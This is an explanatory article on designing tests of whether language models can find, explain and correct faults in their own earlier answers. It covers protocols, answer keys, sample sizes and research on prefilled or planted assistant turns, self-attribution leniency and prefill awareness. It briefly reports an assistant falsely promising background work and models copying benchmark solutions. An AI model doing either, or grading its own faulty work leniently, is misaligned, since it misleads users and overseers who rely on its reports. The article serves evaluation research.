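# Testing whether a language model can find, explain and correct the faults in its own earlier answers

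## What a two-phase self-review evaluation is

A two-phase self-review evaluation tests whether a language model can find, explain and correct the faults in its earlier answers. In phase one, the model answers a set of tasks without being told that a review will follow. In phase two, the tester shows the same model its answers and asks it to identify the faulty ones, explain what is wrong with them and correct them.

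Research on this subject goes by several names, including "self-correction" and "self-verification", and has no standard protocol. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed earlier work and found no consensus on when models can do this. They also criticized many of the studies for leaving the research question undefined or for evaluating unfairly. Two papers on self-correction may use quite different tests, so a figure from either one means little unless the reader knows how the test was designed.

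### How a chat model receives a conversation

A language model takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and continues it. Developers turn such a model into a chat model by training it further on text laid out as conversations, but it still works by continuing text. The central point of Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software library for running models, is that a chat is still just a sequence of tokens.

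Each message in that sequence has a role, usually "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person's messages or "assistant" for the model's replies. A small program called the chat template joins the messages before they reach the model and adds special tokens to mark the boundaries between turns. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the result "a single flat token sequence". In many formats, the sequence ends with a marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

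The model therefore rereads its "own earlier answer" as text rather than recalling it from memory. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the whole conversation again with each request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise tells developers who manage a conversation by hand to include the model's previous output in the next input. (Anthropic also has a trial feature in which its servers keep the conversation for a few minutes so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still takes in the earlier reply as input.) So when somebody asks a chatbot "are you sure?", the software supplies the original question, the first reply and the new message together, and the model reads its first reply as a passage labelled as the assistant's.

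The assistant label doesn't prove that the model wrote the passage. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves, so a tester can use the label to attribute to the model a mistake it never made. A prefill is text that a tester places in the model's part of the conversation. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for such text in the last message, where the model continues the reply from the point at which the text ends. Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject requests of that kind.

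The label does affect the outcome, though. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing the role label around a faulty text, while keeping every other byte the same, altered how often models flagged the fault.

Some models write out reasoning before they reply. If a tester copies only the visible answer into phase two, the model has less information than it had when it wrote that answer. Anthropic asks developers to send a response back unchanged, including any reasoning blocks, and OpenAI returns the reasoning in encrypted form so that developers can send it back.

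### The protocol, with one worked item

When asked "Is 9791 a prime number?", GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, once answered that it is not, because it factors into 13 × 751. In fact, 9791 is prime, and 13 × 751 is 9763.

In a full self-review evaluation, the model first gives this answer in phase one, as one of many. The tester then marks every answer against an answer key, which is an independent standard for whether an answer is faulty. The key can be a reference answer, a software test, a checklist or the judgement of a human marker. Here the key is "prime", and the tester records the answer as faulty without telling the model. In phase two, the tester gives the question and the answer back to the model, preferably among other answers that were right, and asks for a review. The model should then produce a flag, which is its verdict that the answer contains a fault; an explanation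 of what the fault is and where it lies; and a correction, which is the replacement answer. The replies below are invented to show what success and failure look like for this item.

| Phase-two output | A sound reply | A failed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The answer is wrong. | The answer is right. |
| Explanation | 13 × 751 is 9763, so these are not factors of 9791. | The mistake is that 751 is not a prime number. |
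| Correction | Yes, 9791 is prime. | No, 9791 is 7 × 1399. |

A reply can mix the two columns. A model might flag the answer and correctly explain that 13 × 751 misses the target, but then propose 7 × 1399, which makes 9793. It might also reach the right answer, "prime", with a worthless explanation based on whether 751 is prime. 751 is prime, but that doesn't affect whether it is a factor. A model that rejects "no" on a yes/no question can only answer "yes", so a right correction on this item is weaker evidence than it would be on an open-ended question.

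The detection rate is the share of faulty answers that the model flags. Testers also need to count false flags, which are flags on correct answers, because a model that flagged every answer would have a detection rate of 100%. Testers mark the corrections against the answer key, but the explanations usually need a human reader or a judge model, which is a separate language model, to mark them.

The test scores finding, explaining and correcting faults separately because a model can succeed at one and fail at the next. The reviewing model must have written the answers itself in phase one, because models treat their own errors differently from those of other models. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, all six models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than wrong answers from other models.

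Few studies run every step. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested flagging and correction but not explanation. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions and told it to answer without any reasoning and rate its confidence. They then showed it each question again, with its reply after the words "Your answer", and asked whether the reply was correct, with a single letter, Y or N, as the response. They number their phases from 0, so this review is their "Phase 1". A last prompt repeated all of this along with the verdict and asked what the model believed the right answer was. Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. In the terms above, the detection rate was about 32% and the rate of false flags about 2%.

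### What the test is for

The test is meant to show whether people can rely on a model's account of its own mistakes when nobody else checks. If they can, a person can accept the answers the model stands by and spend time on the ones it flags. Given Gemma's results, this would work poorly, because the person would accept two thirds of the wrong answers.

A model can check its work and still miss errors or fail to fix them. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten terminal agents, which are models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. After reaching a complete solution, the agents checked it 99.53% of the time on average. When a check turned up an error, the error was real in 92.65% of cases. But the checks missed many wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. These agents were therefore much more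 reliable when they reported an error than when they reported that a solution was correct.

The philosophical paper *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that a model with the knowledge to see that an answer is wrong will not necessarily say so when asked. It distinguishes the information a system contains, which an outsider could in principle recover from its internal states, from the information available to its self-assessment, which shapes its judgements about its own conclusions. A language model can contain information that is not available to its self-assessment.

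Kumaran and colleagues give a small example of this. They looked at the wrong answers that Gemma had changed on review and tried to predict which of the new answers were right. Neither the model's stated confidence nor anything else in its overt behaviour helped much. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations did better, scoring 0.614 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That signal is weak, but it was absent from the model's replies. The only way to find out how reliable self-reports are is to compare them with an answer key.

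### The origin in "snowballing" errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) used an early version of the two-stage design in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* to study why language models hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. They suspected that some hallucinations occur because the model commits to an answer in its first word and then makes up whatever is needed to support it. The common explanation was that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

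To test this they wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, on which a wrong answer would call for a false claim that is easy to check:

- Is this number prime? All 500 numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer was always yes, and a model that said no would have to invent factors.
- Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The right answer was always no, and a wrong answer would need a name.
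- Given a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one particular city to another? Again the answer was always no, and a wrong answer would need a flight that did not exist.

The models committed early. GPT-4 opened with "yes" or "no" 95.67% of the time, and it got 83.4% of the questions wrong. For the second stage, the researchers took the false claim out of each wrong answer and put it by itself to the same model in a new session. After the answer about 9791, for instance, they asked GPT-4 whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and then whether it is divisible by 751, and it said no both times.

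The first version of the paper covered GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4. In the conference version, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added Llama 2 70B Chat, an open model from Meta. The table shows how many wrong answers contained a false claim that the model rejected when it saw the claim alone.

| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
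| GPT-3.5 | 396 of 410 | 125 of 339 | 98 of 153 | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 417 of 442 | 346 of 374 | 323 of 435 | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 474 of 487 | 215 of 248 | 257 of 265 | 94% |

These are the published averages, which weight each task equally. The GPT-3.5 average includes an error, because the paper prints 98 of 153 as 68.6% when it is 64%. Correcting this would lower the average to about 66%. The average also doesn't show how much GPT-3.5's results varied by task. The model detected nearly every false flight but barely a third of the false factors.

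The result supports the idea of snowballing, since a model that rejects its own claim in a fresh session already had the knowledge to reject it. The test is an easier form of self-review than the protocol described above, because the researchers had already found the fault and extracted it from the answer, so the model didn't have to search for it. They also didn't ask for a correction, and they tested only wrong answers, so the rate of false flags is unknown.

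That last gap matters most for the primes. "No" is the wrong reply in the first stage of that task but the right one in the second, so a model that habitually says no would appear to make errors and then detect them. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in March 2024, GPT-3.5 called 473 of the 500 primes composite and then rejected its own factors in 470 of those cases. A habit of saying no would produce much the same figures, and the design cannot rule it out. Such a habit could not explain the results on the other two tasks, where the original mistake was a "yes".

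The repeat also shows how quickly these results go out of date. In less than a year, the average detection rate rose from 67% to 90.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 87% to 93.4% for GPT-4, because OpenAI kept updating the models behind those names. The scores of all three models are now only of historical interest, since newer systems have long since replaced them.

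## Phase one: collecting the answers and deciding which are wrong

Phase one must produce a set of the model's own answers and a reliable record of which are faulty. The tester chooses tasks, has the model answer them, stores the answers unchanged and marks each one against an answer key. A bad choice at any of these steps distorts the phase-two scores, however well the tester runs the review.

### Choosing the tasks

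The tasks have to be hard enough that the model gets some of them wrong, but not so hard that the tester can't tell which. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) found few existing tasks that met both conditions. Strong models already got grade-school maths right. Human markers could not check replies that depended on expert knowledge or very long documents, and they disagreed about whether a summary covered the important points.

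The researchers wrote three tasks around things that models found difficult. The first asked the model to invent a maths problem, with a solution, that met several requirements. The second asked it to check every part of a claim against a supplied text. The third asked it to answer a factual question, or notice that the question contained a false detail. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave wrong answers about 62% of the time on each task, although the tasks needed only school maths and facts from Wikipedia. A current model would probably make fewer errors.

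### Sampling the answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling method then picks one. Greedy sampling always picks the most probable token. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks less probable tokens. A temperature of 0 means greedy sampling.

Suppose that under random sampling a model gets a certain question right 70% of the time. The tester collects a wrong answer in the other 30% of runs. If the model then answered the question afresh, without reviewing its first answer, it would still be right 70% of the time, and the tester could mistake this for self-correction. Kumaran and colleagues used greedy sampling throughout for this reason. Gemma had already given the answer it favoured, so a better second answer could not come from a lucky draw. However, greedy sampling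 leaves out the occasional slips that people see when a product samples at random.

Those slips differ from the errors a model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong greedy answers and drew 15 more answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. They tested nine models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. As the models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent ones stayed about level or increased.

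Models also had more trouble recognising their self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true and used the probability of the reply "True" as a score. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76 when the wrong answers to the science questions were inconsistent errors and 0.63 when they were self-consistent, where 0.5 again means a guess. The drop appeared in all eight comparisons (four models, two sets of questions) and ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. Two testers using the same model and questions could therefore report different detection rates because one sampled at random and collected more inconsistent errors, which are easier to detect.

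Written reasoning changes the errors as well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off and collected eight answers to each problem. For every problem with at least two wrong answers, he calculated the probability that two of them, picked at random, were the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

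Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give one particular wrong answer, a. If five of the eight answers are wrong and four of those five agree, C is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 0.6. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average C from 0.38 to 0.51 and cut the number of problems with two or more wrong answers from 117 to 25. The average rose on all five benchmarks at both model sizes. It also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning, so the loss of easier problems doesn't explain the rise.

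A reasoning model therefore gives the tester fewer errors, but it would repeat a larger share of them. It may also be worst at flagging these repeatable errors, but that is a guess, because Tan and colleagues did not compare models with reasoning on and off.

Testers can't always choose the sampling method. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists the temperature setting as having no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. Testers can have such a model answer each question again without seeing its first answer, to measure how many errors resampling alone would fix.

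### Storing them unchanged

Discarding the answers and regenerating them when needed is unsafe, even with greedy sampling, because the tester may mark one text and ask the model to review another. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the services through which developers use models still give varying output at a temperature of 0. One cause is rounding. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, replies can change with the number of requests that a machine processes together, or with the number and version of its graphics processors. Reasoning models are affected most, because a tiny difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

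The tester should save the exact text of each answer, with the model version and settings, and should not tidy it. If the tester fixes a typo or cuts a rambling reply down to its last line, the answer is no longer quite the model's own, and the edit may have removed the fault.

The reasoning is harder to keep. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that developers can't switch off this model's reasoning and that its reasoning blocks are "tied to the model and the conversation". A tester who saves the blocks may therefore be unable to use them in a fresh conversation in phase two.

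The tester has to keep the right answers in the set to count how many of them the model wrongly flags as faulty. Kumaran and colleagues kept all 7,227 of Gemma's answers, about 5,460 right and 1,770 wrong.

The share of wrong answers in the collection also affects how many of a model's flags are correct, even if the model behaves in the same way. If a model flags 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and half of 1,000 answers are wrong, it raises 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 89% of its flags are correct. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, it raises 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so 30% are correct.

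### Four kinds of answer key

| Answer key | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss | How it can reject a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | A wrong final result | Bad reasoning or a lucky guess that ends at the right result | The answer has an unexpected form |
| Software tests | Code that fails to do what the tests check | Anything the tests don't cover | A test demands a detail that the task never mentioned |
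| Checklist | Missing or wrong parts of a long answer | Anything not on the list | An item asks for something a good answer doesn't need |
| Human marking | Faults that nobody foresaw, including faults of reasoning | Whatever the marker overlooks or doesn't know | The marker is mistaken, or marks by taste |

Questions with exact answers are the easiest to mark, since a program can compare each reply with the reference answer. Althoubi's program kept a separate record of replies it could not read. Before he removed these, one model seemed to give 20 different answers to questions with four options. A tester who counted unreadable replies as wrong would later ask the model to find a fault in an answer that might be right.

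Freely worded answers are hard to mark even when the questions are trivia. Kumaran and colleagues had a judge model, GPT-4o, mark Gemma's answers and compared the results with exact text matching. The two methods agreed on 93.2% of first answers and 83.8% of the wordier second answers. The researchers treat this as confirmation that the judge introduced no systematic bias, but an agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements favored one verdict. The methods disagreed on 6.8% of the 7,227 first answers, or about 490, which is a large number compared with the total of about 1,770 wrong answers.

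Software tests run the model's code and accept any solution that behaves properly, but they can't show where the solution came from. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped one coding test after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Checklists suit long answers that have no single right form. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used about ten yes/no items per problem. For self-review, the tester must also decide how many failed items make an answer faulty, and this choice has a large effect. If a model satisfies each of ten items 95% of the time, independently of the others, it satisfies all ten only 60% of the time. A rule that treats any failed item as a fault would count 40% of its answers as faulty.

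Human marking is the most flexible key and the slowest. In the study by Kamoi and colleagues, it took about six minutes per answer.

### Faults that are not factual

An answer can be entirely true and still be faulty because it ignores an instruction. In the task of inventing maths problems, GPT-4's replies broke an instruction 57% of the time and contained faulty reasoning 25% of the time. So that broken instructions could be marked, Kamoi and colleagues used only requirements that a reader can check objectively, such as including a given phrase or using no numbers except integers, which rules out instructions like "Make the problem interesting".

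Breaches of a written behaviour policy are harder to mark, because applying the policy takes judgement. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used judge models to search ChatGPT conversations for bad behaviour, much of which also broke the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one conversation, the assistant kept promising to work on a task in the background and giving delivery times, though it couldn't work in the background, and the user waited for hours. This clearly broke the rule on honesty. In another, the assistant ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of help, which Sheahan classes as a borderline breach of the rule against redundant text. Each message would have been fine on its own, so a marker who saw only single answers would have missed the fault.

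To allow for such differences, the judge models scored the severity of each problem from 0 to 7, and Sheahan compared their scores with labels from human experts. GPT-5 came closer to the experts than the older o3 did, and o3 came closer than o1, so a policy key of this sort depends on the model that applies it. A self-review test needs a yes or no for each answer, so the tester would have to decide in advance how severe a problem must be to count as a fault, and should leave out borderline cases or report them separately.

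### How many questions a test needs

The detection rate is a proportion of the faulty answers, so its precision depends on how many of those the tester has, and the total number of questions matters only indirectly. The usual formula for the sample size is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of faulty answers, p is the true detection rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. The tester doesn't know p beforehand and so assumes 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 10 percentage points:

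n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96

A model that is wrong 5% of the time needs about 96 / 0.05, or 1,920 questions, to produce that many faulty answers.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Questions for a margin of 10 points | Questions for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 192 | 768 |
| 20% | 480 | 1,921 |
| 5% | 1,920 | 7,683 |
| 1% | 9,604 | 38,416 |

These figures are averages, and a tester who asks 1,920 questions could by chance get anywhere from about 77 to 115 errors, so it is sensible to ask some more. Comparing two models needs twice as many faulty answers from each, about 192, to estimate the difference between them with a margin of 10 points. Gemma's 1,770 errors were plenty, and put the margin on its 32% detection rate at about 2 points.

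Benchmarks that models have nearly solved don't produce enough errors. With a single answer per problem, the reasoning models that Althoubi tested got 3.6% to 5.2% of MATH-500 wrong, or 18 to 26 errors. With so few errors, a measured detection rate of 50% has a margin of about 20 points either way, so the true rate could be as low as 30% or as high as 70%.

Testers can get more errors in several ways, each with a drawback. They can pool several benchmarks or use harder tasks, but answers to harder tasks are usually harder to mark. Marking 1,920 answers by hand would take 192 hours at six minutes each. They can tell the model not to reason, as Kumaran and colleagues did, but the result then applies only to answers given without reasoning. They can also raise the share of bad answers in the set. Sheahan's test set contains more problematic behaviour than real traffic does, which is fine for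 measuring a detection rate but would exaggerate the share of flags that are correct.

Drawing many answers to the same question provides less information than drawing the same number of answers to different questions. If a model makes the same mistake eight times and treats it the same way on every review, the eight errors provide only as much information as one. Ninety-six wrong answers from 12 questions could therefore provide only as much information as 12 wrong answers. For this reason, Althoubi calculated his margins of error over questions rather than individual answers.

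### When the key is wrong

If the key rejects a right answer, the tester records a fault that was never there. The model may review the answer in phase two and quite properly stand by it, and the tester then charges it with missing an error. The damage is easy to work out. Let f be the share of supposedly faulty answers that are really right, d the true detection rate and q the rate of false flags. Then:

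measured detection rate = (1 − f) × d + f × q

The model in the earlier example answers 1,920 questions and gets 96 wrong. If the key also rejects 2% of its 1,824 right answers, or about 36, the tester has 132 answers marked wrong, 27% of which are right. If the model then flags 70% of its real errors and no right answers, its measured detection rate is only 51%. Even if it flagged every real error, the rate would be 73%. The key's mistakes lower the rate this much because real errors are so rare, and they would lower it more for a more accurate model.

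SWE-bench Verified shows that real answer keys can be far worse than that. It has 500 programming problems from open-source projects, each with a description of a bug or missing feature and a set of tests that the model doesn't see. OpenAI released it in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, three engineers to each problem, to remove the unfair ones. It then became a standard measure of coding ability.

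For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, the company audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

- In 49 problems (35.5%), the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a valid fix that used another name failed.
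- In 26 problems (18.8%), the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The other 7 (5.1%) had various other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were hard for o3. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the 500 problems. The audit also counted flawed problems, not wrongly rejected answers. A model can write bad code for a problem with unfair tests, so the share of flawed problems can't be used directly as f in the formula.

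Tests that reject valid fixes are a serious problem for self-review, because the errors to be reviewed come from the problems that a model fails. If a model writes a valid fix but uses a different function name from the one the tests expect, its answer is marked wrong even though the code has no fault to find. The model could pass only by guessing the name or remembering it. Some models do seem to remember such details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't mention, along with the software version that had introduced it.

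OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. The engineers named tests that check too little as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Such tests let incomplete work pass, which causes the opposite mistake in phase two. When a model correctly reports that its own fix was incomplete, the report is recorded as a false flag.

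Testers can reduce the effect of mistakes in the key by checking it before phase two begins. In the example above, a person could check all 132 rejected answers in about 13 hours, at six minutes each, and then check a sample of the accepted ones. It would be quicker to wait for the review and recheck only the answers in which the model finds no fault. But that would favour the model, because it would remove the key's mistakes from the model's misses and leave them among its detections.

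## Why the reviewed answers must be the model's own

A tester could skip much of phase one by writing the errors. Changing 96 right answers into wrong ones yields as many faults as putting 1,920 questions to a model that is wrong 5% of the time, and the tester knows exactly where each fault lies. But a model that detects these planted errors may still miss the ones it makes itself, for four reasons:

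- Planted errors differ from the errors that a model makes.
- The gap in knowledge that led a model into an error can also hide the error from it.
- Models judge work they have just produced more leniently.
- A model sometimes notices that an answer attributed to it is not its own, and then the test measures something else.

The evidence on the knowledge gap is indirect. Experiments bear directly on the other three.

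### Planted errors are easier to recognise

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, planted errors in the training data of three small models to try to teach them to correct themselves. The models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, in versions with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

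They trained two versions of each model for each task. One version learned from worked solutions with no errors. The other learned from a mixture in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. For example, working out 1234 × 5678 involves adding 9872 and 86380 to get 96252. The planted error gives 106252, as if the model had carried a 1 by mistake. The training taught the model to produce the admission and the right step, but not the wrong step before them.

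To make the planted errors realistic, Wu and colleagues looked at the mistakes that models made after training only on correct solutions, then wrote a program to imitate them, for instance by adding or dropping a carry or changing a digit. To check the multiplication errors, they collected 100 solutions with a real error from each model. For each solution, they used the program to produce 10,000 errors for the same step and looked for an exact match to the real one. They found a match for 95.3% of Qwen2.5's errors, 96.0% of Llama's and 99.0% of Gemma's.

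In the test, they cut a solution off just after its first error and had the model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model admitted a mistake in the next step, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The table shows how often the models recognised each kind of error.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Real errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
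| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The share of errors that the model corrected fell steeply in every case except Qwen2.5 on multiplication, where it still fell from 99% to 40%.

Recognition fell this far even though the planted errors matched the real ones almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context. Their program put errors at random places in a solution, while real errors occur where the model tends to go wrong. A model that checks a step by working it out again will usually get a different result from a randomly planted error, but it may well repeat a real error and so miss it. The experiment doesn't show whether the models checked their steps this way.

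Gemma's result on multiplication is the best evidence, because the planted errors covered 99% of its real ones. The larger fall on Sudoku is harder to interpret. The researchers report the matching check only for multiplication, so the planted Sudoku errors may have differed in kind from the real ones.

The version trained only on right solutions made the "real" errors and the version trained on planted errors reviewed them, so this was also not strictly self-review. The two versions share a base model and should make similar mistakes, but the figures might be somewhat different if one version had reviewed its own errors.

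The bigger limit is that these were tiny models that learned to say a fixed phrase on toy tasks. Developers now mostly teach self-correction through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chat models. But they do show that planted errors can give a misleading detection rate even when they look just like real ones. Kumaran and colleagues' work on a larger model without this special training offers some support. They found that Gemma 3 27B detected errors better in answers it had not written.

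Having a language model write the errors may not help much either. When Wu and colleagues tried this in early experiments, the models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made implausible mistakes. The researchers thought that careful examples in the prompt might help, but that writing them would be much like writing the original program.

### A gap in knowledge can hide the error it caused

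Suppose a model has learned the wrong year for a treaty. It gives that year in phase one, and in phase two it can check its answer only against that same year. If a tester plants a different wrong year, the model will probably flag it, because it differs from the year the model learned.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, 70 because it holds a false belief and 30 because it makes a slip despite knowing the right answer. If in phase two it flags all and only the answers that differ from its beliefs, it flags the 30 slips and none of the 70 false beliefs, so its detection rate is 30%.

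Now the tester plants a wrong answer to each of the 1,000 questions, always one that the model doesn't believe. The model flags all of them, a detection rate of 100%. It even flags the planted answers to the 70 questions on which its own belief is false, although its corrections there will be wrong. The model has the same knowledge and reviews in the same way in both tests, which differ only in where the errors came from.

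Some of the evidence fits this account. Tan and colleagues found that models had more trouble recognising errors that they repeated in all 16 answers than errors that appeared in only some of them. A false belief would produce repeated errors, but a faulty habit of reasoning could too.

In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, models often recognised an error and then failed to correct it. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of its real multiplication errors and corrected 40%, which left 38% recognised but uncorrected. The researchers write that when a model recognised an error but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the wrong step, even when they sampled its answers at random. They also report that repeats made up 25% of all Qwen2.5's failed corrections, which is too low to fit with "almost always", so the true frequency is unclear. Whatever caused the error was evidently still there when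 the model tried again. Since the model had recognised these errors, the gap they show is in its ability to correct a fault, not to notice it.

A lack of skill does not fully explain why models fail to recognize errors. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one. A model that can't find a move may well be able to check it, yet recognition of real errors still collapsed. In the "snowballing" experiments, models already had the knowledge to reject most of their own false claims.

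A knowledge gap therefore probably keeps a model from noticing some of its errors but not others, and the proportion will vary with the task. To test this directly, a researcher would have to establish what the model knows about each question, separately from its answer, and then compare how often it detects false beliefs with how often it detects slips. Repeated sampling, which Tan and colleagues used, is a rough way to tell false beliefs from slips.

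### Models are lenient towards work they have just produced

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied whether models judge their own work more favourably than the same work when it seems to come from elsewhere. They separately varied which model wrote the work and whether the conversation made it look like the reviewing model's own.

One of their tests used programming problems from SWE-bench, the larger collection from which OpenAI drew SWE-bench Verified. They picked problems that a weaker model had failed, so that there would be plenty of wrong answers. A model received the description of a problem and the relevant files, and wrote a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. It also rated how correct the patch was on a ten-point scale. The benchmark's software tests served as the answer key. The researchers asked for the rating in three ways:

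- In a fresh context, the user shows the patch in a new conversation and doesn't say who wrote it.
- In the next turn, the patch stands in the assistant's previous message and the user asks for a rating.
- In the same turn, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

They measured how well the ratings separated right patches from wrong ones with a statistic called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It has a simple meaning. Pick one right patch and one wrong patch at random, and compare their ratings:

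AUROC = P(right patch rated higher) + ½ × P(equal ratings)

The model's AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. A model that rates patches at random scores 0.5, and one that always rates right patches above wrong ones scores 1. Out of 100 pairs of one right and one wrong patch, the model would put about 1 in the wrong order in a fresh context, 8 in the next turn and 11 in the same turn.

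Most of the change came from the wrong patches, whose ratings rose more than those of the right patches when the model saw them as its own work. In a self-review test, this would mainly lower the detection rate. The AUROC may understate the problem because it depends only on the order of the ratings. If every rating rose by two points, the AUROC would stay the same, but a tester who counted any rating below 5 as a flag would get fewer flags.

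Khullar and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.99 for patches from another model, in both the next-turn and same-turn arrangements. They take this as evidence that the leniency depends on the model having actually written the code. However, according to the figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches in one condition and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the other, while according to the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the rater throughout. If the caption is right, the conditions differ in which model did the rating as well as in whether that model wrote the code, and Claude Sonnet 4 may simply be less prone to the leniency.

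Better evidence comes from an experiment in which each model rated its own patches and every other model's, both in a fresh context and in the turn right after the patch. Ratings rose most between the fresh context and the next turn when a model was rating its own patches. A tester who put another model's faulty patch in the assistant's turn would therefore miss much of the leniency, even though the conversation looked the same.

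Telling a model that it wrote something has much less effect. Khullar and colleagues tested this on patches with security flaws, not in the correctness test. They told the models that they had written the patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The ratings shifted much more when the model had really written the patch and it appeared in the assistant's turn. So a planted error labelled "you wrote this" is not a substitute for the model's own output.

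The score of 0.99 in a fresh context is surprisingly high, given that SWE-bench's tests reject some valid code. But these flaws in the tests affect all three arrangements, so they are unlikely to explain the drop from 0.99 to 0.89.

That score also limits the argument about knowledge gaps. In a fresh context, the model could tell its own right patches from its wrong ones almost perfectly, so it had the knowledge to judge them. For these programming problems, at least, the position of the answer in the conversation mattered more than any gap in the model's knowledge.

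### A model may notice that it did not write the answer

Suppose a tester plants an error in an assistant turn and asks for a review, and the model replies, "I did not write that." The reply is true, but the test has no suitable score for it. Recording a missed fault penalizes the model for a true statement, while recording a flagged fault credits it for noticing that someone else wrote the text, whether or not it found the error.

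Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models notice such text. They collected 1,527 questions about trivial preferences, such as tea or coffee. They avoided harmful or controversial subjects because a model might disavow a harmful statement without suspecting that somebody had inserted it. They put each question to a model in seven wordings and kept it only if the model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 gave stable answers to 652 questions.

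The researchers then inserted text that argued for the other option. For the main results, they had the model under test write this text, so that the style would not differ too much from its own. They inserted it as visible reasoning before the answer, as the opening words of the answer, or as a complete earlier reply. After the model had continued the conversation, they asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

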